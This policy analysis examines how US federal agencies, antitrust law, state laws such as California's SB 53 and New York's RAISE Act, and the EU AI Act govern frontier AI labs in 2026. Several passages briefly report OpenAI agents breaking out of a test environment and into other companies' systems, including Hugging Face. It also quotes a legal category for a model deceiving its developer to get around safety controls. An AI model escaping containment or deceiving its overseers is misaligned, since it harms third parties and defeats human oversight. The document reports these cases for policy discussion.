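Officials use discretionary power case by case, without general rules published in advance. Regulatory capacity, by contrast, outlasts any one decision. Every regulator uses some discretion, so the difference is one of degree. Four tests help to judge how discretionary a decision was: whether officials published the rules in advance, treated similar companies alike, gave reasons, and offered a way to appeal.

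| Test | Chip controls | Pentagon designation | Mythos and Fable | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules published in advance | Mostly | A statute, read in a new way | No | No |
| Equal treatment | Mostly, apart from private deals | Same clause for all suppliers, penalty for one | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stated reasons | Yes, for general rules | A memo that Anthropic saw only after suing | Legal provisions, but no account of the threat | None in public |
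| Appeal | Within the Commerce Department, and to a limited extent in court | Two courts, after the decision | Negotiation, and a customer's lawsuit | No formal decision to appeal |

Chip controls come closest to ordinary regulation. A designer can calculate whether a chip will exceed the performance threshold before making it, and the same threshold applies to Nvidia and AMD. The controls differ most from ordinary regulation on appeal, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still argue in court that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

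Equal treatment is the hardest test to apply to the two June cases. Anthropic could no longer serve two of its models to anyone, while OpenAI could still serve a small group of partners. Some people suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. The difference could also be because OpenAI had shown its models to officials before release and agreed to their request, and because its models may not have had the same weakness. The public cannot tell which explanation is right, because the government has not published its assessment of either company's models.

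The GPT-5.6 case does worst on the tests overall, although the government's action was the mildest. An informal request leaves nothing for a court to review. The Pentagon treated Anthropic much more harshly, but because it used formal powers, Anthropic could make it produce a memo, defend its claims and abandon some of them.

### Speed and flexibility against favouritism

The case for discretion is strongest in an emergency. If a model can write working attacks on software that nobody has fixed, a regulator that has to propose a rule and invite comments will act months too late. Publishing the reasons for a restriction could also help criminals. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The June restrictions ended in less than three weeks, which limited the harm they could do if they were a mistake.

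These arguments justify acting before explaining, but not withholding an explanation forever or leaving the next lab to guess what would cause a shutdown. Officials could give a company classified reasons, or defend an order before a judge in private. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Senator Josh Hawley, whose own bill would require testing, was glad that the administration was doing some of this work informally but wanted "a little more process around it".

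Discretion also changes labs' spending incentives. A lab can protect its products under published rules by meeting the requirements, but when officials decide each case privately, a good relationship with the White House may protect them better than another month of safety testing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

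Some evidence suggests that access mattered more than compliance in June, but it is incomplete. Officials met Anthropic's technical staff, and the company may have fixed the problem that worried them. Bad relations also did not prevent the company from getting its models back within 18 days, while it was fighting the same administration in two courts. But two of the president's most senior advisers had advocated for Anthropic, and a smaller lab might not have been able to reach them.

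## Competition law and the largest AI companies

Competition law gives federal officials many of the powers they otherwise lack over frontier AI. Under the Sherman Act of 1890 and later laws, the Justice Department and the FTC can demand documents, question executives under oath and take companies to court. But Congress wrote these laws to protect competition, so they apply much more to how AI companies do business with each other than to what their models can do.

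### What the law can and cannot reach

Under the Clayton Act of 1914, the agencies can ask a court to block a merger that may substantially lessen competition. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British company whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals also use. Nvidia gave up the $40 billion deal two months later.

The law also bars monopolisation, which means winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out rather than by competing better. One method is exclusive dealing, in which a company's contracts stop its customers or suppliers from working with competitors. Such contracts are usually legal unless they close off a large part of the market to rivals.

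A company does not break US competition law just by being large. In 1966 the Supreme Court distinguished monopolisation from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". If a lab came to dominate the market because it had the best model, officials would have no grounds to act under that law.

Competition law does not regulate a country's share of an industry. If a court split Google into four American companies, firm concentration would fall, but the American share of the world's compute would stay the same. Competition law also has no test for whether a model is safe. A small lab could comply with it and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons.

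### How Microsoft took on Inflection's staff

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, a Californian lab with a chatbot called Pi, without buying the company. The hires included two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also reportedly paid about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection could still sell the same technology to others. It used the money to pay back its investors and carried on as a smaller business.

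If Microsoft had bought Inflection for $650 million, it would have had to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days, because the price was above the 2024 reporting threshold of $119.5 million. But the duty to notify applies to purchases of voting shares and assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, while non-exclusive licences and job offers do not.

The agencies can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report, and the FTC reportedly began to look into this one in June 2024. By then the staff had moved, and a court can't order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell shares or a factory.

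Larger deals have followed the same pattern. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its leaders, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Some investments also avoid notification because they are in non-voting shares, such as those Amazon and Google reportedly held in Anthropic.

### Reviews in Britain and the European Union

British merger law reaches further. It covers deals that give one company "material influence" over another, which can fall well short of control, and it can treat a team of employees as a business. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at five AI deals:

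| Deal | CMA decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | Not a merger (May 2024) | A small investment gave Microsoft no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, but cleared (September 2024) | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside its powers (September 2024) | Anthropic's British sales and the overlap with Amazon were too small |
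| Google and Anthropic | Not a merger (November 2024) | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Not a new merger (March 2025) | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not gained control since |

The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. It regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but Inflection's European sales were too small for the Commission to review the deal on its own authority. Seven member states had asked it to step in, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that a country cannot refer a merger to the Commission if it has no power to review the merger itself.

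These decisions are weak evidence that the partnerships are harmless. Merger cases depend on who controls or influences a lab, but much of a cloud company's power over a lab may come from ordinary commercial terms, such as the lab's spending commitments.

### Google, Microsoft and Nvidia

In the most important American ruling so far, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. Those payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021.

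Mehta's remedies, announced in September 2025, bar Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its AI app, Gemini. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search data, which could help AI companies whose chatbots search the web. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had become a new source of competition. The Justice Department had earlier wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the proposal before the remedies hearing.

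Google and the Justice Department both appealed in early 2026. The government had filed the case in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and the court took almost five years to produce a remedy. A remedy that takes this long can stop Google from repeating an old tactic with a new product, but it can't keep up with an industry where the best model changes every few months.

Other inquiries have produced less. In late 2024, the FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses. The Justice Department is reportedly investigating Nvidia for monopolistic practices (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

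The Trump administration has given mixed signals about new cases. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now" and pointed to "at least five frontier AI labs". But the FTC has said it is "very carefully monitoring" the inputs to AI, according to Law360's *Growing Emphasis On Competition In AI* (2026). Baasch is right that the labs compete hard, but they all depend on the same few chip and cloud suppliers.

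### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation began in the summer and concerns the risks that their technology poses to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, so it is not a competition case. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it also covers METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models.

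On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi (2026) first reported this in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, citing a person familiar with the investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also planned to make executives testify.

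The agency was still gathering evidence and had not accused either company of breaking the law. Even so, it can compel the labs to hand over records of their safety incidents, which CAISI cannot. But it would struggle to use consumer law to stop a lab from training a dangerous model that no consumer had used.

### Would more competition make AI safer?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called himself "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few AI companies have gained, according to Fortune (2026). More competition would reduce each company's power over customers and officials. It would also give the government other suppliers if one lab refused its terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's. That could help or harm safety, depending on which terms the lab refused.

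Competition gives labs a reason to hurry. A lab that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, even if both would prefer a slower pace. After an OpenAI model broke into other companies' systems during a test, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

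More labs also mean more chances for one of them to make a serious mistake. Suppose each lab has a 5% chance of causing a disaster over some period, independently of the others. With five labs, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

With ten labs the combined risk would be 40%, and with two it would be 10%. These figures assume that each lab's risk doesn't depend on the number of labs. Two very large labs might face less pressure to rush, which would lower their risk, or they might have enough influence to weaken their supervisor, which would raise it. If each lab's risk rose to 12%, the combined risk from two labs would match that from five labs at the original level.

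The disagreement is largely about whether rivalry or political influence does more to make a lab careless, and there is little direct evidence on either. The 737 MAX shows the danger of political influence, because Boeing had only one large competitor, Airbus, and its regulator deferred to it too much. But Boeing also felt pressure from Airbus to bring out the plane quickly, so a market with only two large companies can have both problems.

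It is also unclear how much competition law could change the number of frontier labs. Felstead cites work by the research organisation RAND suggesting that the market for these models has features of a natural monopoly, where one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argues instead that competition in models, cloud services and chips is healthy and that heavy enforcement would be premature. Either way, a breakup would do little for safety unless somebody also supervised the resulting companies.

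### Can labs agree to slow down?

If competition makes labs hurry, they could agree to slow down together, but competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

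*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies these rules to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other labs, which stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the labs also have little reason to trust each other. A binding contract with inspections and penalties would work better, but it would also be good evidence of an illegal agreement to limit output.

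Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat a catastrophic risk from AI differently, but a lab that lost could have to pay three times the damage it caused. A friendly administration could not stop states or private companies from suing.

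Sharing test methods or reports of incidents is much less risky, but the law seems to discourage some of that too. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, 2026) cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He said its members had discussed how to identify distillation but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", because of antitrust concerns. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption, and the article was written by people who helped shape the bill that would grant one. The labs also have commercial reasons to keep secrets. The law hasn't prevented all cooperation, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025.

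The agencies could remove some of the doubt. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, urged them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety. Companies can also ask the agencies for advice on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

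In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would create an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay developing or releasing models. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce those risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, but they would not need its approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. The notices would stay secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn why a model was late.

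The July bill gives officials less control than the June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Under the June version, companies would have notified the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have asked a court to stop conduct it found unreasonably anticompetitive. Under the July bill, once companies have proved their good faith, the Justice Department can stop them only by showing that their plan would probably increase the risks overall. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

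The idea became more contentious in September, when Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown and an exemption to allow it. Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks they want barriers against new competitors. From the other side of politics, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

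That suspicion is reasonable, because a joint delay would let the leading labs spend less on competing with each other while they kept selling their existing models. But it is a stronger reason to oppose a broad exemption than to oppose clearer rules. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One preferred direct government regulation of frontier AI.

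A federal law that made every lab stop at a defined level of danger would largely avoid the problem, as Felstead points out, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Informal encouragement from officials gives no such protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not escape liability for fixing prices just because government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. If labs agreed to delay their models under the "self-policing" pact Trump requested in September, they could also face antitrust liability.

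## Rules from American states and foreign governments

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, so the binding rules on frontier labs come from American states and the EU. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. The EU's AI Act covers the same companies. These laws mostly require labs to document how they manage dangerous capabilities, disclose part of that documentation and report serious incidents. None requires official approval before a lab releases a model.

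### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then introduced SB 53. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.

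The text in AGORA's archive lists ten subjects that a large developer must cover in its published framework for managing catastrophic risk. They include how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

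Each lab, not the state, decides how much risk is acceptable. A lab can promise little and still comply, but it violates the law if it breaks its own framework. Before 2026, a lab that ignored its published safety policy mainly risked embarrassment.

A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Small developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that these reports go on the lab's website, whereas the EU's similar duties involve disclosure to regulators. Labs may black out trade secrets and security details but must keep the full text for five years.

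Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This gives California some information about unreleased models that CAISI, the federal testing office, can get only if a lab agrees.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A lab with annual revenue of $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's, takes in that much every eight minutes. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing this fine.

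### What counts as an incident in California

The 15-day reporting duty covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

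If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the lab would not have to report that a spy had copied the weights of even the world's best model, as long as nobody got hurt.

The first prominent case came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. No deaths or billion-dollar losses followed, so only the fourth category could plausibly have applied, and it covers a model deceiving its own developer, not attacking another company. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

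A second dispute arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Because labs write their own frameworks, they can word them vaguely, which makes violations hard to prove. The Attorney General does not appear to have sued any lab under SB 53 by early December.

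### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a lab from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The final text, which she signed on March 27, 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

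New York's law uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so it has the same gap on stolen weights. But a developer has only 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A large developer's framework must also describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them. New York's wording could make vague frameworks harder to defend.

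New York also requires large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's text, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the cost of supervision. A privately held lab must name every owner of 5% or more, so officials will learn which cloud companies and chip makers hold stakes of that size. Registration is not a licence, however. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day. The Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act's main duties and up to $3 million for each later one.

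The new office that runs the system is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It can write regulations, including ones that add reporting duties, whereas California's legislators removed their Attorney General's power to issue some regulations under SB 53. The labs have to pay fees that cover the office's operating costs, so its budget depends less on yearly politics than CAISI's does. The department funds its supervision of banks and insurers in a similar way.

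The office is still tiny and made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Hochul said at the time that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office opened registration on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit that was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It is not yet clear how strictly the office or the unit will apply the law.

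### How far a state can reach

California hosts more frontier AI development than any country outside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are headquartered in Silicon Valley. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) called the state "uniquely positioned" to affect AI governance.

Hosting AI labs helps a state most in getting information about them. California's SB 53 protects lab employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Labs may not punish these employees for telling the Attorney General or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation, and large labs must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. California can make these protections effective because so many of the employees they cover work there, under its employment law. New York's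 act has no equivalent section.

New York hosts far less of the industry but can impose almost the same duties. Its act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and a lab that sells to New York's banks and law firms can hardly avoid deploying its models there. A large market gives a state enough leverage to impose disclosure rules, much as in the Brussels effect.

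The Constitution limits how far states can regulate AI. It gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that California's and New York's proposals risk violating this doctrine because their costs far beyond each state's borders outweigh their local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

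The Supreme Court made this kind of challenge harder in 2023. Pork producers had challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, nearly all of which are raised in other states. The Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. The AI companies still have an argument because the justices disagreed about when courts may weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, but SB 53 treats Californian and outside labs alike and mainly requires documents.

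An article on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, objects that one state's rules on training would affect the model everyone gets. This objection is much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which do not prescribe a training method.

### The order of December 11, 2025

President Trump tried to limit state AI laws before Congress had agreed to. Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cannot cancel a state law by itself, so it relies on lawsuits, federal money and a request for legislation.

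The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Signs Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025). The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money under the order, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

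The order required presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the draft had to leave states in charge of child safety, most rules on data centres and computing infrastructure, and their own purchase and use of AI. Officials could add other exceptions, but the order did not name catastrophic risk as one.

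The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026, but Congress did not enact them. The Commerce Department missed the deadline for its review of state laws and still had not released the review that spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), so states could not tell which laws the administration meant to challenge next.

### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

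The administration's first case concerned a Colorado law on discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. The 2024 law required developers of AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare to disclose information and reduce the risk of discrimination. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. xAI sued on April 9, arguing that an AI model is a protected form of expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026).

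On April 24 the federal government moved to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law. It had never before intervened in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups such as races or sexes, and by exempting some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

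The case put the law in doubt within weeks. According to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), the court had paused enforcement by May, and a compromise bill in Colorado would remove the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and move the start date to January 2027. A federal lawsuit can therefore weaken a state law before a court decides whether it is constitutional.

The equal protection argument doesn't apply to SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex. xAI's free speech argument might, because California makes labs publish statements they might prefer not to make. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts, but a lab could object that an assessment of catastrophic risk is an opinion. The Justice Department does not appear to have brought a similar case against SB 53.

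### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers American labs because it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trains the model. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it for regulators to deal with.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Every provider must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documents for the regulator and give companies that build on the model the information they need. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

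The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. DeepSeek-V3.2, at roughly 4 × 10^24, would fall below all three thresholds. But the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or number of users, which the state laws do not allow. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

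A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories to the safety and security chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they release it. They also agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and some other harms within 15 days. The attack on Hugging Face looks closer to a serious cybersecurity breach than to anything on California's list, but the duty to report it would depend on whether the Act covered the model involved.

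OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $65 billion could be fined just under $2 billion. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

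The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants and AI that controls safety functions in machinery. Companies now have until December 2, 2027, to comply for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that already need safety approval. In the meantime, labs still have to meet the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

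| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines a year later |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
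| Power to withdraw an unsafe model | None in the act | None in the act | Yes, from the European market |

### British tests and the Manchester Compact

Britain has no frontier AI law, and its AI Security Institute can test American models only because the labs let it. On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The institute said the result supported the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI had given both models.

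The institute's influence depends on how others use its results. OpenAI's rating system requires stronger safeguards at higher ratings, so an outside test that confirms a rating makes it harder for the company to relax those safeguards. Under SB 53, OpenAI could also face a penalty if it fails to follow its published framework. A British test could therefore have legal consequences in California that it does not have in Britain. But OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and British officials had no power to delay the release.

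On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham has indicated that the compact's principles should come before a British AI bill, so other governments may have to accept commitments that Britain has not yet put into law. The United States does not appear to have responded publicly. It is likely to be a difficult partner, since it refused to sign the much vaguer declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

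### What the labs have changed

The state laws have changed the legal status of the labs' safety policies more than their content. According to SB 53's findings, the main labs were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though some didn't give enough detail. The law also lets labs meet its transparency-report requirement with the system cards they already publish for new models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, on requiring labs to adopt and publish such frameworks. A rule that requires what companies already do is easy to pass and follow, but it only prevents them from weakening their current practices.

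*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. It describes a system in which companies design their own precautions and the government checks their claims. It also argues that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it learns of enough serious incidents. One of the report's contributors now works for the state office that receives the incident reports and another for Anthropic, so they know the system well but have a stake in it.

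Checking compliance is the weaker part of these rules. Neither state law lets officials test a model or requires an independent audit. The European Commission can do more, because the AI Act lets it demand access to a model for its own evaluation and have an unsafe one withdrawn from the EU. But it cannot stop a lab from training that model in Texas, selling it in the United States or using it for internal research. California could probably forbid some of this within its borders, because the companies are based there and its police power covers public safety. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would also have barred developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Congress could override any later state law of this kind.

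Companies complain most about having to follow several sets of rules. Perault and Ramaswamy describe the state proposals as complex and costly to administer, and when Google signed the European code, it said the EU's rules risked slowing AI development there. For now, the differences between California's and New York's rules look manageable for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lab that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both states' ordinary deadlines, and one framework can satisfy both states if it is detailed enough. Both may accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports if one is created.

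The rules could soon diverge more. On the first day of California's legislative session in December 2026, lawmakers introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Some of these bills would control how labs test and develop models, so a lab could no longer comply just by publishing another document. They could also conflict with the preemption clause in the draft Great American AI Act.

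## Why federal regulation has not kept pace with the industry

Congress has more authority over frontier labs than any state or the European Union, yet three states and the EU have passed binding rules on the labs and Congress has not. People usually attribute this to the industry's political spending, officials' reliance on the industry's expertise, the economy's reliance on its investment, rivalry with China, the difficulty of passing any federal law, or a deliberate choice not to regulate AI. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each implies different outcomes, and enough happened in 2026 to test them.

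### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies pay lobbyists to argue their case to officials. They or their owners also pay for advertising that helps friendly candidates and hurts unfriendly ones. If this money explains the lack of a federal AI law, we would expect politicians who want to regulate AI to lose elections because of it, or to avoid the subject for fear of losing.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That is half of CAISI's annual funding. The older technology companies still spend more individually. Meta, for example, spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

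The newer companies account for most of the growth in lobbying spending. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as before, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Not all of this spending is opposition to regulation, since Anthropic favours stronger rules than most of its competitors.

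Most of the campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna.

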